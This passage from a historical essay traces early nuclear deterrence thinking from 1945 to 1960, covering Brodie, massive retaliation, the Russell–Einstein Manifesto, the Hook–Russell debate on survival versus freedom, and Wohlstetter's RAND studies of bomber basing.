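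Accidents hardly entered into the argument. Brodie expected any attack to follow a period of obvious and serious hostility, so the victim would know who had struck. He did not consider what a false alarm might do during such a period, and one of his precautions made that danger worse because it would let a mistaken officer start a war without Washington's approval. Brodie wanted the commander of the retaliatory force to have enough authority to act alone once he had established for certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, since an attack might kill the government or cut its communications.

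### From one bomb to two scorpions

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device. Brodie had expected other countries to be able to make bombs within five to ten years and had reasoned about what would happen then, so the news did not weaken his argument. But it showed how little practical guidance the argument gave.

McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the decision to build a hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, all hoped that the world could avoid developing the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable". In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, three senior officials recommended that Truman go ahead. He asked whether the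 Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and approved the recommendation.

The United States may not have needed hydrogen bombs to deter a country that had them. Brodie had written that having more bombs than the other side would make relatively little difference, because both would suffer incalculable destruction. By that reasoning, a few hundred atomic bombs that could survive an attack might have been enough. Bundy cites a study by the physicist Herbert York, who concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time, protected meanwhile by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. But officials had no agreed standard for how much retaliation was enough, so they tried to match or outdo whatever the enemy might build. Some, including George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, advised on the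 hydrogen bomb without knowing how many atomic bombs were in the stockpile.

Oppenheimer (1953), in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, thought that America's nuclear lead would be little comfort within ten years, because its twenty-thousandth bomb would not in any deep strategic sense offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind, with a programme perhaps half as large as the American one had been four years earlier. He compared the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other but only by risking its own life.

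Oppenheimer meant the image as a warning, though it has become a common way to describe a stable stand-off. He expected the two countries to reach this position long before anyone could hope for an end to their quarrel, and he did not claim that the danger would restrain them. The comparison also leaves out the condition that Brodie had put first, which is that each side has reason to hold back only if the other could still retaliate after being attacked.

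Oppenheimer blamed secrecy for much of the bad thinking about the bomb, because people who knew the facts could find nobody to discuss them with. His example was an Air Defense Command officer who had said that American policy was to protect the striking force but not really the country, since defending the whole country would interfere with retaliation. Oppenheimer called this folly. Yet the officer's priorities were fairly close to those of Brodie, who had put preserving the power to retaliate first and saving lives second. The officer was relying on deterring the Soviet Union to keep Americans alive, while Oppenheimer wanted some protection in case deterrence failed.

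The Soviet Union exploded its first thermonuclear device the month after Oppenheimer's article appeared. In September 1953 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, moved its symbolic clock from three minutes before midnight to two. It warned that atomic explosions from Moscow to Chicago would soon end Western civilization. The hydrogen bomb had certainly made war more destructive, but anyone who accepted Brodie's argument could think it had also made war less likely.

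### Massive retaliation

The Eisenhower administration decided to rely more on deterrence, partly to save money. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech of 12 January, Dulles (1954) compared the plan to the way a town deals with burglars. People lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every house, because they rely on the police to punish thieves. The United States was spending over $50 billion a year on security and expected budget deficits of $9 billion and $11 billion. Dulles argued that the country had to prepare for every kind of war as long as an enemy could choose where and how to fight. It would now depend mainly on a capacity to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing".

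Dulles believed such a threat had already worked in Korea. He thought the communists had stopped fighting because they feared a wider war. The threat may have mattered, but it is hard to know how much, because Stalin had died less than five months before the armistice.

He did not spell out which acts would bring which response. He wrote that local defence would always be important, and his colleagues explained the policy in different ways. Ten weeks later the country was still having "a confused discussion" about what he meant, according to TIME's *The New Focus* (1954). *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a critic's article of March 1954 available at Teaching American History, counted at least fifteen references to cost in a speech of about 3,500 words.

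The critic's main objection was that a threat of atomic retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly on the weapon or vast superiority in it, and the Soviet Union could now retaliate in turn. The administration was also cutting three army divisions and 100,000 naval personnel, so a president facing another small war would be more likely to have to choose between using atomic bombs and doing nothing. Atomic retaliation would not work against revolutions either, since bombing Moscow would not stop a communist uprising in Italy.

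William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, turned such complaints into a general account in his November 1954 paper "The Requirements of Deterrence". He argued that a government making a threat has to convince its opponent that it can carry the threat out, that the opponent would then lose more than he could gain, and that it really would act. Dulles could easily show that America had the means. But Soviet leaders would judge American intentions from what the country had done before, what its officials said and what its public would support. The United States had fought a long war in Korea, with heavy losses, without using atomic bombs, and it had even less reason to use them over a small country in Asia now that the Soviet Union could bomb American cities. If the communists tested the threat, the president would have to start an atomic war or back down, and backing down would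 make the next threat harder to believe. Kaufmann proposed fitting the response to the offence, which meant keeping enough conventional forces to fight a limited war.

Li (2016) stresses that Kaufmann expected nuclear weapons to remain part of American strategy because of their enormous deterrent power. But Kaufmann doubted that they could deter everything.

Brodie's own argument gives Dulles a better defence than his critics allowed. If retaliation would be catastrophic and the prize is a single province, even a 2 or 3 per cent chance of retaliation should deter an aggressor. But the aggressor can bring that chance close to zero, for instance by arming rebels instead of sending an army. In May 1954 Vietnamese forces with Chinese weapons and advisers defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu, and the United States did not retaliate. Dulles had threatened grave consequences only if the Chinese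 army openly attacked Indochina, which it never did. His threat may have kept the Chinese army out, but it did not save the French, so the episode fits both his view and that of his critics.

In Europe the problem was more serious, because NATO thought it could not stop a Soviet invasion with ordinary forces. In 1954 it decided that it would use small atomic weapons on the battlefield against one. Draper reports the results of a NATO exercise the following June, in which 268 bombs falling on German soil would have killed about 1.5 to 1.7 million people in less than three days and wounded another 3.5 million. Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, still argued for limited nuclear war in a 1957 book, though he withdrew the idea four years later. Battlefield weapons made an American response more believable, because a president could use them without immediately attacking Soviet cities, but they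 also threatened to destroy the allies they were supposed to protect.

### Churchill and von Neumann in 1955

On 1 March 1955 Winston Churchill, in his last months as British prime minister, told the House of Commons why his government was building a hydrogen bomb. In the parts of the speech that Bundy quotes, Churchill saw "an immense gulf" between the atomic bomb, which for all its terrors had left war within human control, and the hydrogen bomb, which had not. But he suggested that safety might turn out to be "the sturdy child of terror, and survival the twin brother of annihilation".

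Churchill had this hope because he thought the hydrogen bomb had made the Soviet Union almost as vulnerable as Britain. Atomic bombs threatened a small, crowded island far more than a country whose people were scattered over a huge area, but a hydrogen bomb could poison much more land with fallout. If he was right, the new weapon had strengthened deterrence where Franck and colleagues had thought it weakest. Ten years earlier, they had doubted that bombing such a dispersed population could make up for American losses. Churchill admitted that deterrence would not restrain a lunatic, or a dictator in the mood of Hitler in his final bunker, and he offered no remedy. He also expected the West to keep a large lead in hydrogen weapons for several years, so he was not yet describing two equal powers.

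John von Neumann had by then joined the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1950 he had reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once, but his essay "Can We Survive Technology?", published in *Fortune* in June 1955, was calmer. He argued that technology had outgrown the earth. Earlier inventions had let people trade, govern and fight across larger areas, and there had always been room to expand. Now the largest weapons could affect whole continents, and political units were too small and unstable for them.

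He did not think governments could solve this by banning dangerous technologies, because useful and harmful technologies depend on the same knowledge. He also expected new political forms to develop, but thought first guesses about them were usually wrong. He wrote that there was "no cure" for progress and no complete recipe for surviving it. People would have to rely on a long series of small, correct decisions, with patience, flexibility and intelligence.

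This was more modest than anything Burnham or the federalists had proposed, and it describes fairly well how governments went on to manage the danger. But it is incomplete as advice, because von Neumann could not say which decisions would be correct. Whether it works also depends on how much damage one mistake can do. If a single wrong decision would start a nuclear war, even a small risk of error adds up over many decisions, just as a small yearly risk of war does over a century. Small steps are sensible where people can notice and correct their errors. Governments could therefore make von Neumann's approach much safer by giving themselves more time and fewer irreversible decisions.

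### Whether anyone had a theory

Deterrence had a partial theory by early 1946. Viner and Brodie had explained why two states with atomic bombs might not attack each other, and Brodie had identified the main condition, that the victim must be able to retaliate. Later strategists added a great deal to this theory but did not have to replace it.

Nobody could use the idea of deterrence to settle practical questions, such as whether Truman needed a hydrogen bomb, or how many bases the air force needed and how far apart they should be. Dulles could invoke deterrence to justify a policy that Kaufmann thought would fail to deter. Progress was slow partly because few people worked on the subject. Draper finds that Viner dropped it after 1945. The problem also seemed less pressing while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and secrecy kept most scholars from seeing the numbers they would have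 needed.

By the mid-1950s, many people in the West had gone from doubting deterrence to taking it for granted. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter's RAND paper, quotes the British physicist Patrick Blackett reporting that "most current opinion" held that strategic air power had abolished global war. Blackett then asked how little effort the West could make and still keep it abolished. Nobody had yet shown publicly that either side's bombers would survive a surprise attack.

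The advocates of world government in 1945 cannot be blamed for ignoring work on deterrence that did not yet exist, but those who wrote later had less excuse. Burnham published *The Struggle for the World* a year after Brodie's chapter appeared, yet he dismissed fear of retaliation without asking whether a country could protect its means of retaliating. The federalists could fairly answer that Brodie had not proved a country could do so.

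## Whether survival would cost freedom, 1945–1961

World government, an American empire and lasting deterrence might each have kept people alive while leaving them less free. Writers of the time made three claims about this risk. Some predicted that modern weapons would produce tyranny. Others proposed coercion to prevent atomic war, as Burnham did with his world empire and Russell with his ultimatums. Others said they would accept tyranny if the only alternative were extinction. A writer could make any one of these claims and reject the other two. George Orwell predicted a slave empire but dreaded it. Russell still detested communist rule in 1958, though he was willing to risk it.

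In his Atlantic Monthly article of November 1945, Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. He had in mind an imperfect government and a war that would leave a third of humanity alive, whereas by the late 1950s people were comparing totalitarian rule with human extinction.

### Orwell's stable tyranny

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an October 1945 column for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, Orwell thought the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make. He argued that expensive dominant weapons tend to lead to despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. Muskets, which almost any country could make, helped the American and French revolutions succeed, whereas tanks, battleships and bombers favoured large industrial states. A bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended national sovereignty and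 the police state, though it might also have plunged everyone into barbarism. But Orwell gathered from Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could afford one.

Orwell questioned the common assumption that bigger wars would follow. He thought the two or three states with bombs would most likely agree tacitly never to use them on each other, and would threaten only people who could not retaliate. Burnham's *The Managerial Revolution* had forecast three great empires, and Orwell expected a self-appointed oligarchy to rule each of them. Because the empires could not conquer one another and their subjects could not revolt, he thought the result might be an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity", with each state in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbours.

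Two years later, in *Toward European Unity* (1947), part of the *Partisan Review* series *Future of Socialism*, Orwell described three possible futures. In the first, the United States would attack while it still had its monopoly, but he doubted that a democracy would easily commit such a crime, and he thought new rivals would arise anyway. In the second, the cold war would continue until several countries had bombs and used them to destroy the industrial centres, leaving survivors to live by subsistence farming. In the third, everyone would be too frightened to use the bomb. He called this "the worst possibility of all", because the superstates might then last for thousands of years. The only remedy he could imagine was to make democratic socialism work across western Europe, as an example of a free society that did not live for money or power.

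Orwell therefore accepted, some months before Brodie's chapter appeared, that mutual fear could prevent atomic war, but he disagreed with the advocates of deterrence about what that peace would be like. He expected a tyranny, and he thought it would be worse than a war that destroyed industrial civilization. This ranking makes sense only if the tyranny would last much longer than the ruin.

Orwell's argument explains the superstates' survival better than their enslavement of their own people. A government can use an atomic bomb against a foreign capital, but using one against a revolt in its own capital would destroy what it wants to rule. To explain the enslavement, Orwell had to rely on his general rule that expensive weapons favor despotism. That rule already had exceptions, since Britain and the United States had built huge fleets of bombers and kept their elections.

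### The garrison state

Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, had described a different route to tyranny in "The Garrison State", a January 1941 article. Aircraft had exposed whole populations to attack, so he thought governments might organise them for war. Power would pass from businessmen, specialists in bargaining, to "specialists on violence", soldiers who had also learned to manage industry and public opinion. Elections would lose their importance, everyone would have to work, and rulers would use repeated war scares to keep people obedient. Lasswell presented this as a possible future that people could still avoid. In a 1950 book he urged Americans to protect civilian control of the armed forces, freedom of information, civil liberties and a free economy.

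The bomb strengthened Lasswell's argument, because a country that could lose its cities in a day could not wait until war began to mobilise. Lasswell blamed the loss of freedom on permanent danger, whereas Orwell blamed it on the cost of weapons, so if deterrence made people feel safe, it would reduce the chance of Lasswell's garrison state but not of Orwell's empires.

Many Americans worried about secrecy in particular. Harold Stassen, a naval captain and former governor of Minnesota, warned that total secrecy would make the government authoritarian and restrict science. According to Time, he wanted the United Nations to police the world with five bomber squadrons, ten fighter squadrons and 25 American atomic bombs. Nobody would make any more atomic bombs after that, though he did not explain how Russia would fit into the plan.

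In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress restricted almost all information about making atomic weapons and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the country. In a television broadcast in February 1950, Einstein said the arms race was increasing the military's financial power, bringing citizens' loyalty under close supervision, intimidating independent thinkers, and narrowing the range of public information in the United States.

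Other responses to the bomb threatened freedom too. International inspectors would have watched factory workers and scientists, and a government that dispersed the cities by force would have had to tell tens of millions of people where to live and work. Deterrence required less of ordinary citizens than either plan, apart from taxes and military service, but it needed secrecy about where the bombs and bombers were.

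### How extinction became a serious premise

Russell had warned in August 1945 that everyone might perish, but it was unclear how the atomic bombs of that time could cause this. The hydrogen bomb changed that, at first because its size had no obvious limit. In the same 1950 broadcast, Einstein said it had become technically possible to poison the atmosphere and destroy all life on earth. Two weeks later, Leo Szilard described on the radio how hydrogen bombs designed to spread as much radioactivity as possible might kill everyone.

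The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 made the danger more concrete. A bomb that explodes near the ground draws up earth or coral, which mixes with radioactive debris and falls back over the following hours and days. According to Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, the explosion was equivalent to about 15 million tons of TNT, and an unexpected wind shift carried the fallout over more than 1,500 square miles. The US Atomic Energy Commission later estimated that people across about 7,000 square miles would have needed shelter or evacuation, whereas the Hiroshima bomb had burned out 4.4 square miles. The fallout reached Japanese fishermen who had been outside the official danger zone.

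Fallout of this kind could kill people far from any target, including in neutral countries, but that did not show it could kill everyone. Russell (1954) went further in *Man's Peril*, a BBC radio talk of 23 December, saying that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race. He quoted two retired air marshals and Lord Adrian, a leading physiologist. Adrian said people must face the possibility of radioactivity that nobody could tolerate or escape, and warned that clinging to old loyalties might force them into a fight that could end the human race. The air marshals had expertise in strategy but no special knowledge of how radiation affects a population. Russell's evidence therefore better supported calling human extinction a serious possibility than calling it "quite likely".

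### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The BBC first wanted to follow Russell's talk with contributions from a journalist and the runner Roger Bannister, to give the views of three generations. Russell refused because he intended a solemn appeal against universal suicide. Six or seven million people heard the talk. He compared the two blocs to duellists who both wanted to live but could not say so without seeming cowardly, and he hoped neutral governments would appoint experts to report on the effects of a nuclear war.

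Russell soon decided to ask eminent scientists for a joint statement instead. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* reports that he and Einstein both wanted signatories from across the political divide. Einstein signed shortly before he died on 18 April 1955, and Russell released the statement in London on 9 July. The other nine signatories were the physicists Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Cecil Powell, Joseph Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa, the chemist Linus Pauling and the geneticist Hermann Muller.

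*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) reused most of the broadcast but made several of its claims more cautious. In the manifesto, a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race. The manifesto also reduced the broadcast's figure for the power of a bomb from 25,000 times that of the one dropped on Hiroshima to 2,500 times. The Hiroshima bomb was then usually put at 20,000 tons of TNT, so the lower figure meant 50 million tons, about the size of the largest bomb the Soviet Union tested in October 1961.

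The central question of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto (1955) was "Shall we put an end to the human race: or shall mankind renounce war?" Russell and Einstein welcomed a ban on hydrogen bombs as a first step that would reduce the fear of surprise attack, but they did not think it would be enough, because both sides would start making the bombs again as soon as war broke out. They wrote that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", yet they did not ask for a world government, which both had demanded for years. Their resolution asked governments only to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle disputes peacefully.

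Two signatories added reservations that reflected the dispute between East and West. Joliot-Curie, a communist who led the pro-Soviet World Peace Council, wanted mankind to renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which did not rule out revolutions or civil wars. He also wanted any limits on sovereignty to require everyone's agreement. Muller wanted any nuclear ban to come with a balanced reduction of all armaments, as Western governments did, because Soviet conventional forces were larger.

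The manifesto's question left out the possibility that governments would keep threatening war without ever fighting one. Russell took that possibility seriously. Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, found an unpublished typescript, written after a failed conference of foreign ministers that December, in which Russell credited nuclear weapons on both sides with preserving peace. The manifesto also omitted Russell's statement in the broadcast that he did not want the West to avoid war by abject submission. The omission made it easier for communists to sign, but it avoided the question of what the West should do if the Soviet Union would not cooperate.

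The conference the manifesto had called for met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Seven of its twenty-two participants were American and three were Soviet. It was the first of many meetings at which scientists from both blocs privately discussed nuclear weapons.

### Hook and Russell, 1958

In February 1958 Russell spoke at a rally for the new Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. According to an agency report in the International Socialist Review (1958), he gave humanity an even chance of surviving another forty years, or a risk of about 1.7 per cent a year. He had also come to think that if the Soviet Union refused reasonable terms, the West should disarm, even at the risk of communist domination.

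Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, attacked this view in "A Foreign Policy for Survival", published in *The New Leader*, where Russell had once called for ultimatums. The catalogue of the Russell Archives (2004) dates the article to 7 April 1958. Russell replied in the magazine in May, and Hook answered him in the same issue. The catalogue also lists a second exchange in July, consisting of Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

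Russell later wrote in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought it would be better for the human race to cease to exist than for Russia to rule it. Hook did think some things were worth the risk of extinction, but his main argument was that the West could avoid both outcomes. In *The Cold War and the West*, Hook (1962) again argued that there would be no nuclear war if the West was ready to defend itself with nuclear weapons, and said he was convinced of this. If the West announced that it would disarm regardless, he argued, the Soviet government would have no reason to accept controls. Hook thought Soviet leaders expected to win without a war and doubted their own people's loyalty, so they would attack only if they were sure of an easy victory.

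Hook also denied that surrender would make anyone safe. The Soviet Union and communist China might fight a nuclear war with each other, he wrote, and the West could end up "both Red and Dead". He did not expect a resistance movement to free the West later. The resistance to Hitler had drawn strength from countries that were still free, but a communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons, he pointed out, could threaten to destroy any town that did not hand over its rebels. He also called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

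Russell answered that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive, it might be immensely better than the past. His example was the Mongol empire, which he thought horrible under Genghis Khan and admirable under Kublai Khan a generation later. He admitted in the *Autobiography* that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples, and that his own preference for hope "was not a logical argument".

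Russell had changed his mind since 1945. Lackey quotes him writing in October of that year that he would prefer "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to world domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. Part of the change is easy to defend, because he was then weighing tyranny against chaos, not extinction. He had also become more hopeful about the Soviet Union after Stalin's death. Bone compares two versions of an essay on communism in which Russell first wrote that the regime might possibly become more liberal, then revised this a few years later to say there were signs that it would.

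Hook's best point was that a government's policy affects how likely it is to face the choice. If a promise to resist prevents the attack, the government never has to choose between extinction and submission. But this only worked if Soviet leaders believed the promise, and they could doubt that an American president would destroy his own country to keep it free. Russell had a stronger case if deterrence was likely to fail by accident, because a promise to resist does not prevent accidents.

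### Who may choose, and for whom

Irving Kristol, an American editor, raised the question of value more directly in *The Spectator*, wondering whether "no world should be preferable to some worlds". He argued that people killed by the hydrogen bomb would be no more dead than those killed in earlier wars. *The Quick and the Dead*, a May 1958 editorial in the American ethics journal *Worldview*, answered that destroying human life could never be a reasonable alternative. The editor wrote that a man may choose death for himself, but only so that others can live. *Worldview*'s *To the Summit—Reluctantly* cites an earlier remark by the political theorist Hannah Arendt that a man can choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race.

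Arendt's point weighs against Hook and Kristol because a nuclear war would have killed many people who had not agreed to risk their lives for Western freedom, including Soviet citizens and people in neutral countries. But surrender would also have decided the future of people who had not agreed to it. Hook replied to a different argument, that right and wrong lose their meaning if nobody survives. He compared this to saying that passengers may behave like beasts in the rush for the lifeboats once everyone seems sure to drown.

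The German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued in *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen* (1958; translated into English as *The Future of Mankind*, 1961) that the bomb could destroy life itself and totalitarian rule could destroy everything that made life worth living. He had lived under the Nazis, who removed him from his university post in 1937 and threatened his Jewish wife with deportation. He did not think survival justified every sacrifice, and he allowed that free people might be justified in risking nuclear war to escape totalitarian rule. But he did not think anyone could calculate the right choice in advance.

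Jaspers thought a world state that kept peace by force would itself be a despotism, so he preferred a federation that free states would join by agreement. He believed that no such arrangement would last unless people first changed how they thought and lived, and became willing to sacrifice for freedom without a war to compel them. This may well be true, but a government facing an ultimatum would have had to decide long before such a change was complete.

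### Reversibility, probability and the worth of life

Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether a world tyranny would ever end, how likely resistance was to cause extinction, and how much life under tyranny would be worth. Suppose humanity could have 10,000 more years of free life, worth one unit a year, and a year under tyranny is worth nothing. Suppose also that if the West resists and humanity survives, it stays free. The remaining figures are invented to show how much each assumption matters.

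| Assumption about submission | Expected value of submitting | Resisting is better if its risk of extinction is below |
|---|---|---|
| The tyranny ends after 200 years | 9,800 | 2% |
| The same, but there is a 5% chance that communist powers destroy humanity anyway | 9,310 | 6.9% |
| There is one chance in ten that the tyranny ends after 200 years; otherwise it lasts | 980 | 90.2% |
| The tyranny never ends, and life under it is worse than no life | Less than zero | Any risk, even certainty |

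If resisting carried the even chance of extinction that Russell feared, submission would be better under the first two assumptions and worse under the others. Whether tyranny could be reversed matters most here, but neither man had much evidence about it. Foreign armies had ended Nazi rule after twelve years, but a world tyranny would have no foreign enemies. Stalin's death had made Soviet rule milder without outside force, but the Soviet government still had rivals, so this could not show how it would behave once it had none.

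Russell's case also depends on counting people who are not yet born. If a tyranny would last 200 years, someone who cares only about the next fifty would lose all fifty to it, and on these figures should resist unless extinction is certain. That conclusion requires believing, with Kristol, that life without freedom has no value, and most people who lived under Stalin did not behave as if they believed that.

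### Anders, Herz and Mumford

Some writers refused to rely on either deterrence or an early world government. *Beyond Deterrence* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2013) groups Russell with the German philosopher Günther Anders, the political scientist John Herz and the American critic Lewis Mumford as "nuclear realists". They believed that liberal societies could survive only by rethinking their faith in science and technology. Russell fits the group least well because he still wanted a world government with a monopoly of major weapons as the ultimate solution.

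Anders thought the death camps had shown that any person could be exterminated, and that hydrogen bombs had extended this to all of humanity. In a 1956 book he argued that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine or feel, so they no longer feared those effects as they should. This is a problem for deterrence, which depends on leaders being afraid of the right things. Mumford complained that strategists knew how to count weapons and casualties but did not ask what any of it was for. He thought strategic bombing had already made genocide an acceptable method of war, and that nuclear planners continued to treat it as one.

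Herz took deterrence more seriously. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959) he conceded that it had worked so far, and he understood that it depended on whether an enemy believed the threat. He worried about madmen, misread signals, nervous officers and constant guessing about the other side's intentions. He concluded that a government should threaten nuclear retaliation only against a nuclear attack. A government that answered a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons would be starting a nuclear war. To threaten this, it would have to expect the enemy to fear the resulting destruction more than it did. This was a good objection to massive retaliation, but Herz's rule would have required NATO to keep larger armies.

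DIIS's *Is there a realistic alternative to nuclear deterrence?* credits the group with being among the first to point out the harm a growing national security establishment could do. Their proposals were less developed than their criticism. Herz argued that the territorial state could no longer protect its people from the bomb, since no border could keep missiles out. But he did not expect world government to replace states soon. He wanted the great powers first to reduce tension and respect each other's spheres of influence, and to use the time to develop a sense of common interest in survival. Meanwhile, they would still need weapons that could survive a nuclear attack in order to deter one.

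## Making retaliation survive a first strike, 1951–1960

Herz assumed that a great power could build weapons able to survive a nuclear attack. Brodie had asked for such a force in 1946 but had not worked out what it would take. A group at the RAND Corporation worked that out in the early 1950s, though it had set out to answer a different question.

RAND was a private, nonprofit research organisation in California that worked under contract to the air force. According to RAND's history of this work (1996), its founders expected the best results if researchers had access to the air force at every level and wide freedom to choose their goals. In May 1951 Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, asked Albert Wohlstetter to study where the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the country's nuclear bombers, should put its overseas bases. Wohlstetter had studied mathematical logic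 and worked in wartime manufacturing. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), an admiring collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, recounts that he first took this for a routine logistics problem but became interested after thinking about it over a weekend.

A base near the Soviet Union would put American bombers closer to their targets, but Soviet bombers could also reach it more easily. To compare bases, Wohlstetter had to estimate how many aircraft a Soviet attack would destroy on the ground under each arrangement. Those estimates also bore on whether the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack, so his study of airfields gradually became about whether deterrence would work.

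### Four ways to base a bomber

The air force expected to have about 1,600 B-47s by 1956. These medium bombers could hit a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the nearest bases in the United States were 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet targets. The air force therefore planned to keep most B-47s on about 30 bases at home in peacetime and to send nearly all of them to about 70 overseas bases once war began. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz compared four ways of using the same bombers.

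| System | Where the bombers fly from in wartime | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Bases close to the Soviet Union | Heavy losses on the ground |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Foreign bases farther back | Nearly as exposed, with higher refuelling costs |
| Refuelling in the air | American bases, with the help of tanker aircraft | Tankers use up money that could buy bombers |
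| Refuelling on the ground | American bases, with short stops at foreign airfields | Many foreign airfields needed |

The team gave each system the same task, destroying a large part of Soviet industry, and worked out what each would cost. They counted tankers, bases, supplies and defences, as well as the bombers they expected to lose to Soviet fighters in the air and Soviet bombs on the ground. They also assumed that Soviet commanders could adapt, for instance by concentrating their fighters in the north if every American bomber came over the Arctic.

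Refuelling on the ground was clearly the best option. A campaign that refuelled bombers in the air cost 3.2 times as much, because a B-47 needed more and more tankers as the distance grew. The advanced overseas bases did moderately well if the Soviet Union aimed only 30 atomic bombs at SAC, but with 120 bombs they became as expensive as refuelling in the air. The intermediate bases did worst, because moving back a little raised the cost of reaching the targets without making the bombers much safer.

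The team also considered a single mass raid in 1956, with 120 bombs aimed at SAC. It estimated that, without adequate warning, 15 to 25 per cent of the medium bombers still in the United States would survive to retaliate, compared with more than 80 per cent with adequate warning. Many bases were too near the coast or the Canadian border to count on that warning.

These were estimates of what a Soviet attack could do, and Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they had no reliable knowledge of Soviet strength in 1956. The main Soviet bomber, the Tu-4, could reach the United States only by refuelling on the way or flying a one-way mission. But the gap between the two survival figures was so large that the advice did not depend on an exact forecast.

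### Leaving before the bombs arrive

Wohlstetter and colleagues noticed that some defences kept their value as the enemy grew stronger and others did not. The Soviet Union could build twice as many bombs if the air force spread its bombers over twice as many bases, and bigger bombs if the air force put them in stronger shelters. But a bomber that had already taken off was safe however many bombs hit its base.

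They therefore wanted to keep the bombers inside the American radar network and fly them away when warning came. Bombers would stop at overseas airfields near enemy territory for only two or three hours, in an irregular pattern, so an attacker would probably find the runway empty. They proposed letting suspicious radar readings trigger an evacuation automatically, even if this meant evacuating two or three times a year. Under their plan, evacuating the bombers was separate from sending them to attack, so a false alarm would not start a war.

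The air force resisted at first. Congress had voted $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad in the 1952 budget year alone. After months of briefings, the air force had accepted the main conclusion by late 1953. The final report of April 1954 calls the original plan the "formerly programmed system".

Evacuation takes time, and ballistic missiles would allow very little. Two months before the final report, Wohlstetter and Hoffman, who co-wrote it, warned that its main remedy might not last. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), they expected the defences planned for the 1950s to be useless against an intercontinental missile that arrived with essentially no warning. Early missiles would be inaccurate, but a hydrogen bomb could miss an airfield by a wide margin and still destroy the aircraft on it.

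The group's next big report, in September 1956, was explicitly about deterrence. Zarate and Sokolski credit Wohlstetter's team with coining the terms "first strike" and "second strike". American planners had expected a huge raid on cities and factories, which would give plenty of warning. The team examined a smaller raid in which Soviet bombers flew low, went around the radar lines and hit the American bombers. They found that SAC needed hours, and sometimes days, to assemble crews, aircraft and bombs.

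### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

This work was secret, so most writers on the nuclear stand-off could not have known of it. In January 1959 Wohlstetter made the argument public in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. A longer version, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", had appeared as a RAND paper late in 1958. He attacked the belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other, a belief he attributed to Churchill, Kennan, Kissinger and nearly everyone else who wrote on the subject.

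Wohlstetter first complained that people compared the two sides' forces before an attack, when they should have asked what the victim would have left afterward. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles, ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to make aggression foolish. Wohlstetter replied that an attack on that scale would almost certainly destroy all ten bombers. He put the chance that at least one would survive at about one in a million, even if they were kept in very strong shelters at ten different places.

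He also complained that Western writers imagined Soviet attacks that suited the West, such as a mass of bombers flying straight over the Arctic into radar coverage. A Soviet planner would look for the route and timing against which American forces were weakest.

A country that wanted to retaliate would have to clear six hurdles:

1. It must keep its forces running safely in peacetime, at a cost it can afford and without starting a war through an accident or false alarm.
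2. Enough of the forces must survive the attack.
3. Leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order to the survivors.
4. The bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory, with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. They must get past fighters and defensive missiles.
6. They must destroy their targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated its cities.

An invented example shows how losses at the middle four hurdles multiply. A country has 500 bombers, and an enemy attacks them by surprise.

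| Stage | Share that succeeds | Bombers left if 20% survive | Bombers left if 80% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving the attack | 20% or 80% | 100 | 400 |
| Receiving the order | 80% | 80 | 320 |
| Reaching enemy territory | 80% | 64 | 256 |
| Getting through the defences | 70% | 45 | 179 |

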